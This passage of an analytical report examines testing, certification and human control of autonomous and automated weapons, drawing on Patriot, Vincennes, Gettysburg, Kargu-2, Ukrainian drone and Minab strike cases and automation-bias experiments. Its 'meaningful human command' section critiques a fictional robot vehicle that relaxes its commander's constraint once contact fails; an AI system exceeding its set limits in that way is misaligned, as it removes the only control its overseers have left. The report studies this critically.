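In May 2025 the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to cut its staff from 94 people, 82 of them civilians, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a news report that DOT&E's budget would fall by 80%. Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing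 Loss of 'Honest Broker'* thought the cut could get weapons into service faster but might remove an independent check.

The cut leaves fewer people who can object to a weak test plan. It doesn't directly cancel any flights, because the armed services carry out most of the tests. In fiscal 2025 the office approved 87 individual plans and oversaw 173 systems. The share of testing it judged adequate that year was close to the average for the previous nine, but the year ended only four months after the order, too early for the effects to appear. GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined the staff changes in *Weapon Systems Testing* in June 2026.

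The missiles discussed here were late for reasons other than independent testing, though such testing can delay a weapon. LRASM 1.1's operational test slipped because its hardware was produced late, and AARGM-ER's because the missile had faults. GAO reports that earlier reforms meant to speed up American weapons programmes failed because the Pentagon struggled to carry them out. This evidence suggests that removing testers will save less time than the order implies, even if the office had some redundant staff, and that the loss of testers would be worst for learned recognisers, whose weaknesses take specialists to find.

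### Certification before a contract

In *Hands on the Trigger*, Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that military AI systems meet standards for robustness, human oversight, verification, explainability and privacy before the Pentagon awards a contract. The maker would record the results on a "model card", a standard document listing the assessments performed, the training data, the ways the system is known to fail and the uses it suits. The group argues that brittleness and opacity come from design choices, which are hard to reverse once an armed force has bought the system and depends on it.

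The proposal would catch some problems cheaply. A model card for the Air Force's recogniser would have shown that its training images came from one angle, and a buyer could have asked about other angles before paying. Certification could also require a design that records what the seeker detected and why it matched, a feature that would be expensive to add later.

The card is less suited to proving that a finished missile works, because there may be only a prototype before the contract. When the US Navy wanted to rely on prototype tests in deciding whether to start producing the MQ-25, a refuelling drone, DOT&E judged the evidence inadequate. The prototype's structure, fuel system and communications all differed from those of the aircraft the Navy planned to buy. A list of known failures is also least informative about the dangers of a hidden defence, since nobody knows those failures yet.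 The more fully the card discloses a missile's failures, the more useful it would be to an enemy, so the military would probably keep the full version secret.

A certificate would therefore have to be the first check of several. Richard and colleagues hold that an AI system's owners must keep deciding whether to field it, because some evidence can come only from service. They think tests cannot currently support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave, but narrower claims may be possible, such as what it will do within a limited mission. A comparable claim for a missile might be that it attacks only inside a set area and only when two sensors agree. Engineers can check such a limit without knowing every trick a defender might use, as long as jamming cannot mislead the missile about its position.

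### Fielding early and learning in use

There are serious reasons to put a weapon into service before its tests are complete. LRASM began as a response to an urgent request from the US Pacific Fleet in 2008. A commander who might have to fight next year may reasonably prefer a missile that has worked only in benign conditions to no missile at all. Waiting also gives the enemy time to change its ships and radars, so a very thorough test programme could end up certifying a missile against an outdated defence. Combat also provides a real opponent, which every test range lacks. Even DOT&E wants to use data collected when new systems first enter service.

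Learning in use works best when forces fire a weapon constantly and can observe the results. A drone unit that makes hundreds of attacks a week soon notices when the enemy changes its jamming. It can send video of its attacks to the software's developers and try a new version within days. This approach is risky for software that chooses targets, because the first evidence of a flaw may be a strike on the wrong people.

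Missiles for attacking well-defended targets yield far less data. They are expensive, governments hold many of them back for a major war, and some exist mainly to deter one. If a navy fired 20 in a small conflict and saw no wrong engagements, it could claim with 95% confidence only that the rate of wrong engagements was below about 14%. Even that claim assumes the navy knew what each missile hit. When a missile is out of contact and fails to arrive, its owners may never find out whether the defence destroyed it, jamming led it astray or it struck something else.

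The defender learns from the same attack, perhaps faster. Radar crews know what they saw and which responses worked, and they can examine the wreckage. The attacker may already have built most of its stock. The US Navy plans to bring AARGM-ER into service in late 2026 and decide on full production about three years later, changing the hardware and software between batches. These changes allow improvements, but they also make experience with an early batch weaker evidence about each later one.

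The argument for early fielding is stronger for software that controls a missile's flight and evasion than for software that chooses its target. When untested software picks a poor route or swerves too late, the usual result is a lost missile, a risk its owners can choose to accept. But people on a passing ship bear much of the risk if the software also chooses the target. A navy could therefore field new flight and evasion software early while its officers continued to select each target, and wait for better evidence before letting the missile choose.

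## What has happened when automated weapons were used

Official inquiries have examined several of the worst mistakes made with automated weapons in combat. In most of these cases, software identified the target or supplied the information people used to identify it, and a person then gave the order to fire. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people use a machine's output than of how weapons perform when they choose targets on their own.

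### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based air defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its software classifies each track. Operators can let the system fire by itself or decide themselves whether to fire. On March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

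The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radar missile coming straight at them. They used "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment to send an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but they received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

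The inquiry found that the software's target profile was much too broad. It covered the many kinds of anti-radar missile in the world instead of just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado beginning its descent matched it. With a broad profile, as with a loose threshold, the system misses fewer real missiles but mistakes more aircraft for missiles.

The profile also included the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The battery could send the encrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. An aircraft with a broken transmitter doesn't reply, and neither does a missile, so a profile that treats the lack of a reply as hostile can lead to an attack on an aircraft because of an equipment fault.

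The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors, meaning that the battery was working largely by itself, not that the missile chose its own target. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

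According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews were also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised against generic threats more than they had practised spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A person did make the final decision, but had little time and almost no other information to check the symbol on the screen against.

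In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A military investigation concluded that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Agreement among three groups of people is much weaker confirmation if they use the same kind of equipment or pass the same track to one another, because they can then share a mistake, just as identical missiles can share a flaw.

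Real targets were also rare. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in its 2005 summary on Patriot's performance that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had wrongly classified one in 10,000 of these friendly flights as a missile, and every flight had come within range, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false. The board also judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

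### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

In the worst such mistake at sea, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on July 3, 1988. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. In this case, the machine's data were largely right, but the crew misread them.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and weapons. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered recorded data that showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code. But crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

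At first the crew had plausible reasons to think the airliner was an F-14. Bandar Abbas served military as well as civilian aircraft, and the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. An operator also reported a military identification (IFF) code, which his equipment had probably picked up from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. Once the crew expected an F-14, some of them called out falling altitudes while the recorded altitude rose. The inquiry blamed stress and an unconscious effort to fit the evidence to an expected attack, which it called "scenario fulfillment". The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and the captain fired about seven minutes after it took off.

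The display made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in the ship's combat centre did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a smaller one and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft with similar information and judged that it was not a threat.

Supporters of automation can fairly cite this case. Software that took account of the aircraft's climb and civilian code might not have fired, and fear would not have affected it. But Aegis had done well at tracking the aircraft, which is a different task from identifying it. Patriot's radar also tracked the Tornado, and its software then matched the aircraft to the wrong profile. The Vincennes recordings don't show what Aegis would have attacked if the crew had let it choose.

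### USS Gettysburg and the losses over Kuwait

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea as the jet was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. Faulty equipment and poor human judgment both contributed. The two crew members ejected safely. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

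The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, were attacking the strike group with drones and anti-ship missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for one of those missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several technical problems behind the mistake. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently, and the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had repeatedly gone down. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

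The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and the system labelled the two jets "unknown" rather than "friendly". The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not helped plan that day's air strikes. An officer told investigators that the ships had never had time to find out what did not work between them.

The inquiry held the captain responsible. It found that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion as causes. It omits the faulty IFF, so someone who read only this summary would miss that equipment also contributed to the failure.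 Naval officers told reporters that the software problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

The incident also shows how slowly people may stop an attack that has gone wrong. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute. A voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but Air Force Times reports that the officer overseeing the battle for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Scharre argues that the harm from a failing system depends on how dangerous its task is and how long a person takes to correct the failure. Here, an order after five minutes could have prevented only further launches. If a supervisor took that long to stop an automatic weapon, it might already have fired at everything within reach.

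Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran, and no published inquiry has explained why. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays later, officially unconfirmed reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. If so, a pilot chose the targets, and the incident has little bearing on automated air defence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* lists the jets as destroyed by friendly fire, but that does not explain how anyone mistook them for enemies.

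### The Kargu-2 in Libya

There is much less evidence about offensive weapons that choose their own targets. The best-known report concerns the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. In March 2021, a United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described fighting there a year earlier, in which Tripoli government forces pursued the commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops.

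The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. News outlets then reported that a drone might, for the first time, have killed people without a human ordering the attack.

The panel's report does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target in Libya. It describes what the drone could do and lists it among the weapons used in the pursuit, but identifies no particular strike in which it did so. The wording leaves open which type of drone carried out any given attack, and "remotely engaged" could describe a pilot's choice. The panel mentions heavy casualties from drones in general and attributes no death to a Kargu-2 acting alone. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer,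 later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and his statement doesn't settle what happened in Libya.

An investigator would need to know which mode the operator had chosen, what the drone had been looking for and what it hit. The investigator may be able to tell from the wreckage who made the drone, but not necessarily any of these things. The Libyan case is therefore not evidence that autonomous targeting is accurate or inaccurate. It does show that a force can use a weapon advertised as autonomous and outsiders may have no reliable way to find out who or what chose the targets.

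### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Automated guidance has been used far more in Ukraine, mostly with a person still choosing the target. The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers by live video, but jamming, hills or the curve of the ground can cut the picture in the last few hundred metres of the drone's descent. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks an object on the screen while the picture is still good. Software then follows the object from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it.

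Such a drone is semi-autonomous, and its software only has to find the same object in the next frame. A drone that chooses its own target has the harder task of working out which object in view is a military target. A high hit rate at the first task is therefore weak evidence of how well a drone would do the second.

The most quoted hit rates are estimates. In a March 2025 paper for CSIS on Ukraine's AI-enabled warfare, Kateryna Bondar estimated that 10 to 20% of attacks succeed under manual control and around 70 to 80% with autonomous guidance. That would cut the average number of drones needed for one hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. In October 2024, Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, told Reuters that most drone units hit their targets 30 to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%. He predicted a rate of around 80% with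 AI.

These accounts give similar hit rates for drones with AI but different rates for drones without it. If manual pilots hit 15% of the time, a rate of 75% with AI is five times as high, but if they already hit 40%, a rate of 80% is only twice as high. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of such Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets, so at most 20 to 40% hit them. None of these figures comes from a comparison of similar pilots attacking similar targets under the same jamming, with and without the software. Units may also give the new equipment to their best crews. Both sides change their jamming so often that rates from 2024 and early 2025 may no longer describe the front.

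The hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose 100 take off, jamming or gunfire stops 50 before the pilot can mark a target, and the software guides 40 of the other 50 to a hit. The maker can truthfully report 80%, but only 40% of the drones launched hit their targets. A commander deciding how many to send needs the lower figure, because terminal guidance helps only with the last part of the flight.

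Neither figure counts attacks on the wrong target. If the software loses the marked lorry and drifts onto the car next to it, the log may record only a miss, and it may record a hit when a drone strikes a civilian lorry that the pilot marked by mistake. Some drones used in this war, including Russia's V2U, reportedly find their own targets, but a report that a drone can do this does not show how often it chooses correctly.

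### What investigators know about Minab

On February 28, 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles struck a school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The missiles hit the place that planners had listed as a target. The US military had used the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir, to prepare the strikes. The Pentagon had not published its full report by October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

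Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as military. Satellite images had shown changes for almost a decade. An analyst noticed some of them as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to that database. Staff fed the outdated entry into Maven with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day of the war.

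The officials said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. They could not explain why anyone had expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Since the strike, the company has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies.

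Another account seems to conflict with the idea that the software gave no warning. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software, or one may be wrong. They imply different remedies, because better alerts would not help people who had already decided to ignore them.

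The officials Bloomberg cited said haste and staff cuts also contributed. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, which reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. No one from such a team reviewed the site, and the officials did not know whether a review would have caught the error.

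A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The finding concerns the attacker's duty to check and does not determine how far software caused the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. In a statement carried by NDTV, the Pentagon says that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Even if that is true, it does not show how much Maven's recommendation influenced the people who approved the strike.

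### What the service record leaves out

The known mistakes are probably not representative. An air force knows when it has lost a jet, and the crew's families and colleagues want an explanation. A mistaken attack on a retreating convoy or a remote village is less likely to lead to an inquiry, and the attacker may not know that it hit the wrong target. Near misses are even easier to overlook. The public knows about those involving the second and third jets near the Gettysburg because the first jet went down.

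Armed forces also have reasons to keep quiet. The Navy redacted punishments and many of the conclusions in its Gettysburg report. Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Minab report would stay closed until after the November elections at the earliest, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Crust News in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, warns that punishing every setback in weapons development leads teams to hide errors instead of making fewer. He is writing about tests, but a commander whose weapon has killed the wrong people has at least as much reason to hide the mistake.

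Even a complete list of mistakes would not give an error rate without the number of uses, which armed forces rarely publish. Patriot's use in 2003 is a partial exception. It engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of its eleven targets, or 18%, were friendly. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in about one of every 20,000. Both figures are correct, so critics of Patriot could cite the first and supporters the second. A fairer rate would divide the losses by the number of friendly flights that a Patriot could have fired at, but neither total gives that number.

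Wood points out that armed forces have used autonomous weapons such as Phalanx for decades. However, most of that experience is with defensive weapons used against missiles and aircraft, which are comparatively easy to recognise, and crews can often restrict where and when the weapons may fire. The Patriot cases show that identification can fail even under these conditions when many friendly aircraft are flying.

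A missile sent to find a ship behind an enemy's defences has to search among ordinary shipping traffic, far from anyone who could call it off. Decades of using automated weapons to shoot at incoming missiles provide hardly any evidence of how often such a missile would target a freighter by mistake.

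## What human control can mean, and what it can prevent

Human control covers all the ways people decide on, limit, supervise or stop a weapon's attacks. Supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons both want some human control, according to *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an article on the ICRC's law blog. They disagree about how much is enough, and about whether people who launch a missile and then lose contact with it still control it.

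Scharre divides effective control into two abilities. Operators must be able to predict what a machine will do where they use it, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it goes wrong. The owner of a thermostat in an empty house has only the first ability, because they don't find out whether it worked until they come home. The crew of a missile that is out of contact can also only predict what it will do, and they may never learn whether it worked.

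### Approval, veto and limits

Specialists say a human is "in the loop" when the weapon finds a possible target but a person must approve each attack. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon attacks unless the person supervising it stops it. If the operator does not respond because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off, a weapon that needs approval will not attack, but one subject only to a veto will.

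Limits set before launch still apply when operators have no contact with the weapon. The US military has placed three such limits on autonomous weapons, according to Work: the classes of target in the weapon's stored library, the size of the area it may search, and how long it may search. A fourth possible limit is the number of attacks it may make, which matters most for a drone that carries several missiles.

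The CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine of 1979, shows how limits on a weapon's location and targets can reduce the risk of wrong engagements. It was anchored in place, listened for submarines, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo at a hostile submarine without human supervision. Work considers its risk of a wrong engagement extremely low, because there were no civilian objects under the sea and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A missile that searches for warships could be limited in the same ways, but there would still be merchant ships inside the permitted area.

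Limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate give it fewer chances to make a mistake, but they do not make any single targeting decision more accurate. To stay within them, the weapon must be able to measure its position and the time. A missile carries its own clock, so jamming disrupts a time limit less easily than an area limit.

### What the competing phrases require

"Meaningful human control" is the campaigners' phrase. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, credits the British group Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the debate, as a proposed legal requirement for control over individual attacks. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard law clinic IHRC, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without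 meaningful human control.

Nobody has settled what the phrase means. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe it as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. They report four elements that earlier reviews found in most definitions:

- The operator has enough training and information to make sound decisions about using the weapon.
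- The operator can step in, and has time to understand the situation before doing so.
- Good design and extensive testing have made the weapon predictable and reliable.
- A system of accountability covers the weapon from design to retirement.

American policy requires that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Robert Work, an attack meets this standard as long as the weapon's selection of a target is part of a sequence tied directly to a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack. His interpretation does not require human approval or a human veto during the attack.

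The table applies Work's reading of the American phrase and the four-part version of the campaigners' phrase to weapons already described.

| Weapon and use | Appropriate human judgment | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot confirms each target over a working link | Yes | Yes, if the pilot has time and training |
| Phalanx firing automatically while the crew watches | Yes | Only if the crew has time to stop it |
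| CBU-105 dropped over a chosen group of tanks | Yes | No, because nobody can stop the 40 munitions after release |
| LRASM sent after a particular ship, then out of contact | Yes, if the crew knew enough about the area | No, because nobody can intervene |
| Harpy sent to find any radar of a given type | Possibly, after senior review | No, because nobody can intervene |

Work uses the CBU-105 to argue against compulsory supervision. Its munitions attack within seconds of release, and giving each its own supervisor would take 40 operators. He warns that a blanket rule could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which also can't be recalled and which hit more bystanders. The warning is reasonable for submunitions but weaker for a missile that flies for 50 minutes, because one operator could watch one missile if the link held. Defenders of the stricter phrase can also reply that an artillery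 shell doesn't choose a target after it is fired, so it has less need of a supervisor.

The most common complaint about the campaigners' phrase is that it is vague. The Journal of National Security Law & Policy summarises the American objection that such an ambiguous standard would further obscure the problems. It also introduces an article in which Major Matthew Miller tries to define the phrase through commanders' existing legal responsibility for their subordinates. *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law in the United States, makes the complaint in its title. But the phrase also has support inside the US military. *Taming Killer Robots*, a US Air University paper by Cook, recommends adding it to existing law as a requirement.

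"Control" can also be defined so broadly that it excludes nothing. The ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control* (2018) points out that people write a weapon's software, so the software follows decision processes that people defined. This is true of ordinary programs but less true of a learned recogniser, whose target profile nobody wrote. "Appropriate" control is no more precise than "meaningful" control. The real disagreement is over whether someone must be able to intervene after launch.

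### The proposal for "meaningful human command"

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with command. Their model is mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. A commander would give a machine a purpose, a level of acceptable risk and some constraints, and the machine would act within them. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, had earlier used the term more narrowly, to mean people authorising a machine's actions in advance.

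The argument for the change is that constant supervision works poorly in war. It needs a constant link, which an enemy will attack, and it slows down a machine the army bought for its speed. Hepworth and colleagues add that armed forces already assign responsibility through command, so a machine could fit into arrangements that officers understand.

In their fictional example, a robot vehicle is carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through, so the vehicle relaxes the constraint and goes ahead. The commander approves the detour once contact returns.

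The story is convincing because a wrong turn delays the soldier by only a few minutes. An attack on the wrong ship is irreversible, and approval given afterwards does not help its crew. The vehicle also exceeds its limit after contact fails, when that limit is the only control left. A missile that did the same might leave its permitted area because its commander wanted the enemy ship sunk. Programmers could make some limits absolute, and Hepworth and colleagues want bounded behaviour, but their example treats exceeding a limit as good judgment.

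Another difficulty is that mission command relies on mutual trust between people who have trained together. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot return a commander's trust, but they think the commander's confidence in a tested machine may be enough. Yet their approach to governing the machine aims to shape its decisions with constraints and preferences, not to predict its actions, which they say may be impossible in some circumstances. Without contact, only prediction remains of Scharre's two abilities. "Command" is a good description of how officers give orders to a machine, but it is a poor substitute for a rule about which attacks the machine may make alone.

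### The time budget of a ship's crew

A defending crew may have a working link to its weapons and still lack time. Take a missile flying low over the sea, which the curve of the Earth hides until it is 27.6 km away. It arrives in

27,600 m ÷ 300 m/s = 92 seconds

or, if it is much faster,

27,600 m ÷ 1,000 m/s ≈ 28 seconds.

The crew cannot use all of that time to decide. Suppose, with invented figures, that the radar takes 10 seconds to establish a track and the ship's weapons need the last 15 seconds to fire and hit. The crew then has 67 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 3 seconds for the faster one. An officer who needs 20 seconds to read the display, send an identification challenge and decide can manage one slow missile, but four arriving together leave only about 17 seconds each. Against the fast missile, the officer's only useful decision comes earlier, when choosing whether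 to switch on automatic fire.

More time does not guarantee a better decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but the captain of the Vincennes had several and also fired on the wrong aircraft. A crew can gain time by detecting missiles from further away, for example with a radar aircraft overhead. If the crew detected the fast missile at 200 km instead, it would take 200 seconds to arrive, leaving 175 seconds for the decision under the same assumptions.

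### What remains for the attacker

The crew that launches a missile at a defended ship may have hours beforehand to study the target, consult lawyers and ask for new images, but then be unable to see or communicate with the missile during its flight.

| Situation | Approving each attack | Veto | Limits set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship facing one slow missile | Possible | Possible | Possible |
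| Ship facing a fast missile or a large salvo | No time | Little or no time | Possible, including when automatic fire is on |
| Attacker in contact with the missile | Possible until late in the flight | Possible until late in the flight | Possible |
| Attacker out of contact | Only before launch | Impossible | Possible |

Defenders automate targeting because an incoming missile leaves little time for a human to decide. Attackers usually choose when to fire, and they automate because they lose contact with the weapon after launch. An officer can still approve an attack on a particular ship before launch, but once contact is lost, nobody can confirm that the object the seeker found is that ship. Because the officer's approval covers only the launch, limits on the weapon have to constrain its final choice of target.

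Good limits depend on knowledge, and one of Work's principles is that whoever authorises an attack must have enough information about the weapon's expected performance, the target and the surroundings, including the presence of civilians. A crew firing into an area that nobody has observed recently would find this requirement hard to meet. A missile sent there could fail even the American standard as Work describes it, which is permissive and does not require a veto.

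### The person as a check that can fail

Engineers would treat a supervisor as one more component with an error rate. Suppose a weapon makes 1,000 choices and 10 of them, or 1%, are wrong. If the supervisor catches half of the wrong choices, five remain, or 0.5% of the total.

The supervisor will also stop some valid attacks. If they veto one valid attack in ten, they stop 99, so only five of their 104 vetoes are correct. A commander who saw that most of the vetoes were mistakes might press the supervisor to interfere less. A real check can become a formality this way without anyone deciding to abolish it.

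Mistaken vetoes may reduce a salvo's chance of success only slightly. In the earlier salvo example, each missile had a 61.6% chance of success before rounding. A supervisor who wrongly stopped one valid attack in ten would lower that to 55.4%, but four missiles would still have a 96% chance of at least one success if the vetoes were independent. A navy could therefore accept quite a cautious supervisor where a link exists.

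The supervisor may catch fewer than half of the errors, because cases that are hard for the software can also be hard for a person. A freighter that resembles a warship in the seeker's infrared image will probably resemble one to a person viewing that image. Suppose two of the ten wrong choices are obvious and eight are hard, and the supervisor catches nine in ten of the obvious ones and one in ten of the hard ones. They will catch 2.6 on average, so 0.74% of all choices remain wrong. A trial that used only obvious errors would have shown a catch rate of 90%. Supervisors do better when they have information the weapon lacks, such as the positions merchant ships broadcast.

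### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of relying on it too little.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person looked at ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random.

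People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The figure rose to 25% for those with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But a changed answer is not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. The participants also got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right on average, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

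*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the closest evidence about the military. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, where the picture contained enough information to check that advice.

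| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice in the easier rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Classed as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row adjusts for differences such as age, sex and background in AI. Its 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the gap is probably real, although the cadets made only 20 such errors in all. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made little difference to the public.

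Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the result, but accept that they cannot prove it. Skill at the task may also explain it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and people who can recognise the aircraft need advice less. The estimate adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The surveys were also three years apart.

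The 44% figure is a poor guide to how often a supervisor would veto a valid attack, because it seems to count trials in which the advice agreed with an answer that was already correct. The 516 trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice would produce. If the advice was right in half of them, and the cadets did as well as in practice, about 200 answers would have needed no change, which would account for most of the 229 trials classed as rejections.

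People are probably worse at supervising a weapon than at this task. The advice in the experiment was wrong at random, whereas a weapon that errs 1% of the time gives its supervisor 99 good choices for every bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more such errors when the automation is consistently accurate. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raises no alarm. A supervisor with a veto is especially prone to these.

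The experiment's requirement that cadets commit to an answer before seeing the machine's might be worth copying, because it forced them to look at the aircraft for themselves. An attacker choosing a ship before launch has time to work that way. A ship's crew with 67 seconds might manage it once, but a crew with three seconds could not.

### Recall and self-destruct

Recall is an order to a weapon in flight to turn away, crash harmlessly or destroy itself. It can stop an attack that was a mistake from the start, or one that became a mistake after launch, for example because a ceasefire began or a hospital ship entered the area. It helps only if somebody discovers the problem in time. At Minab, a recall could have saved the school only if someone had noticed the outdated database entry while the missiles were in the air.

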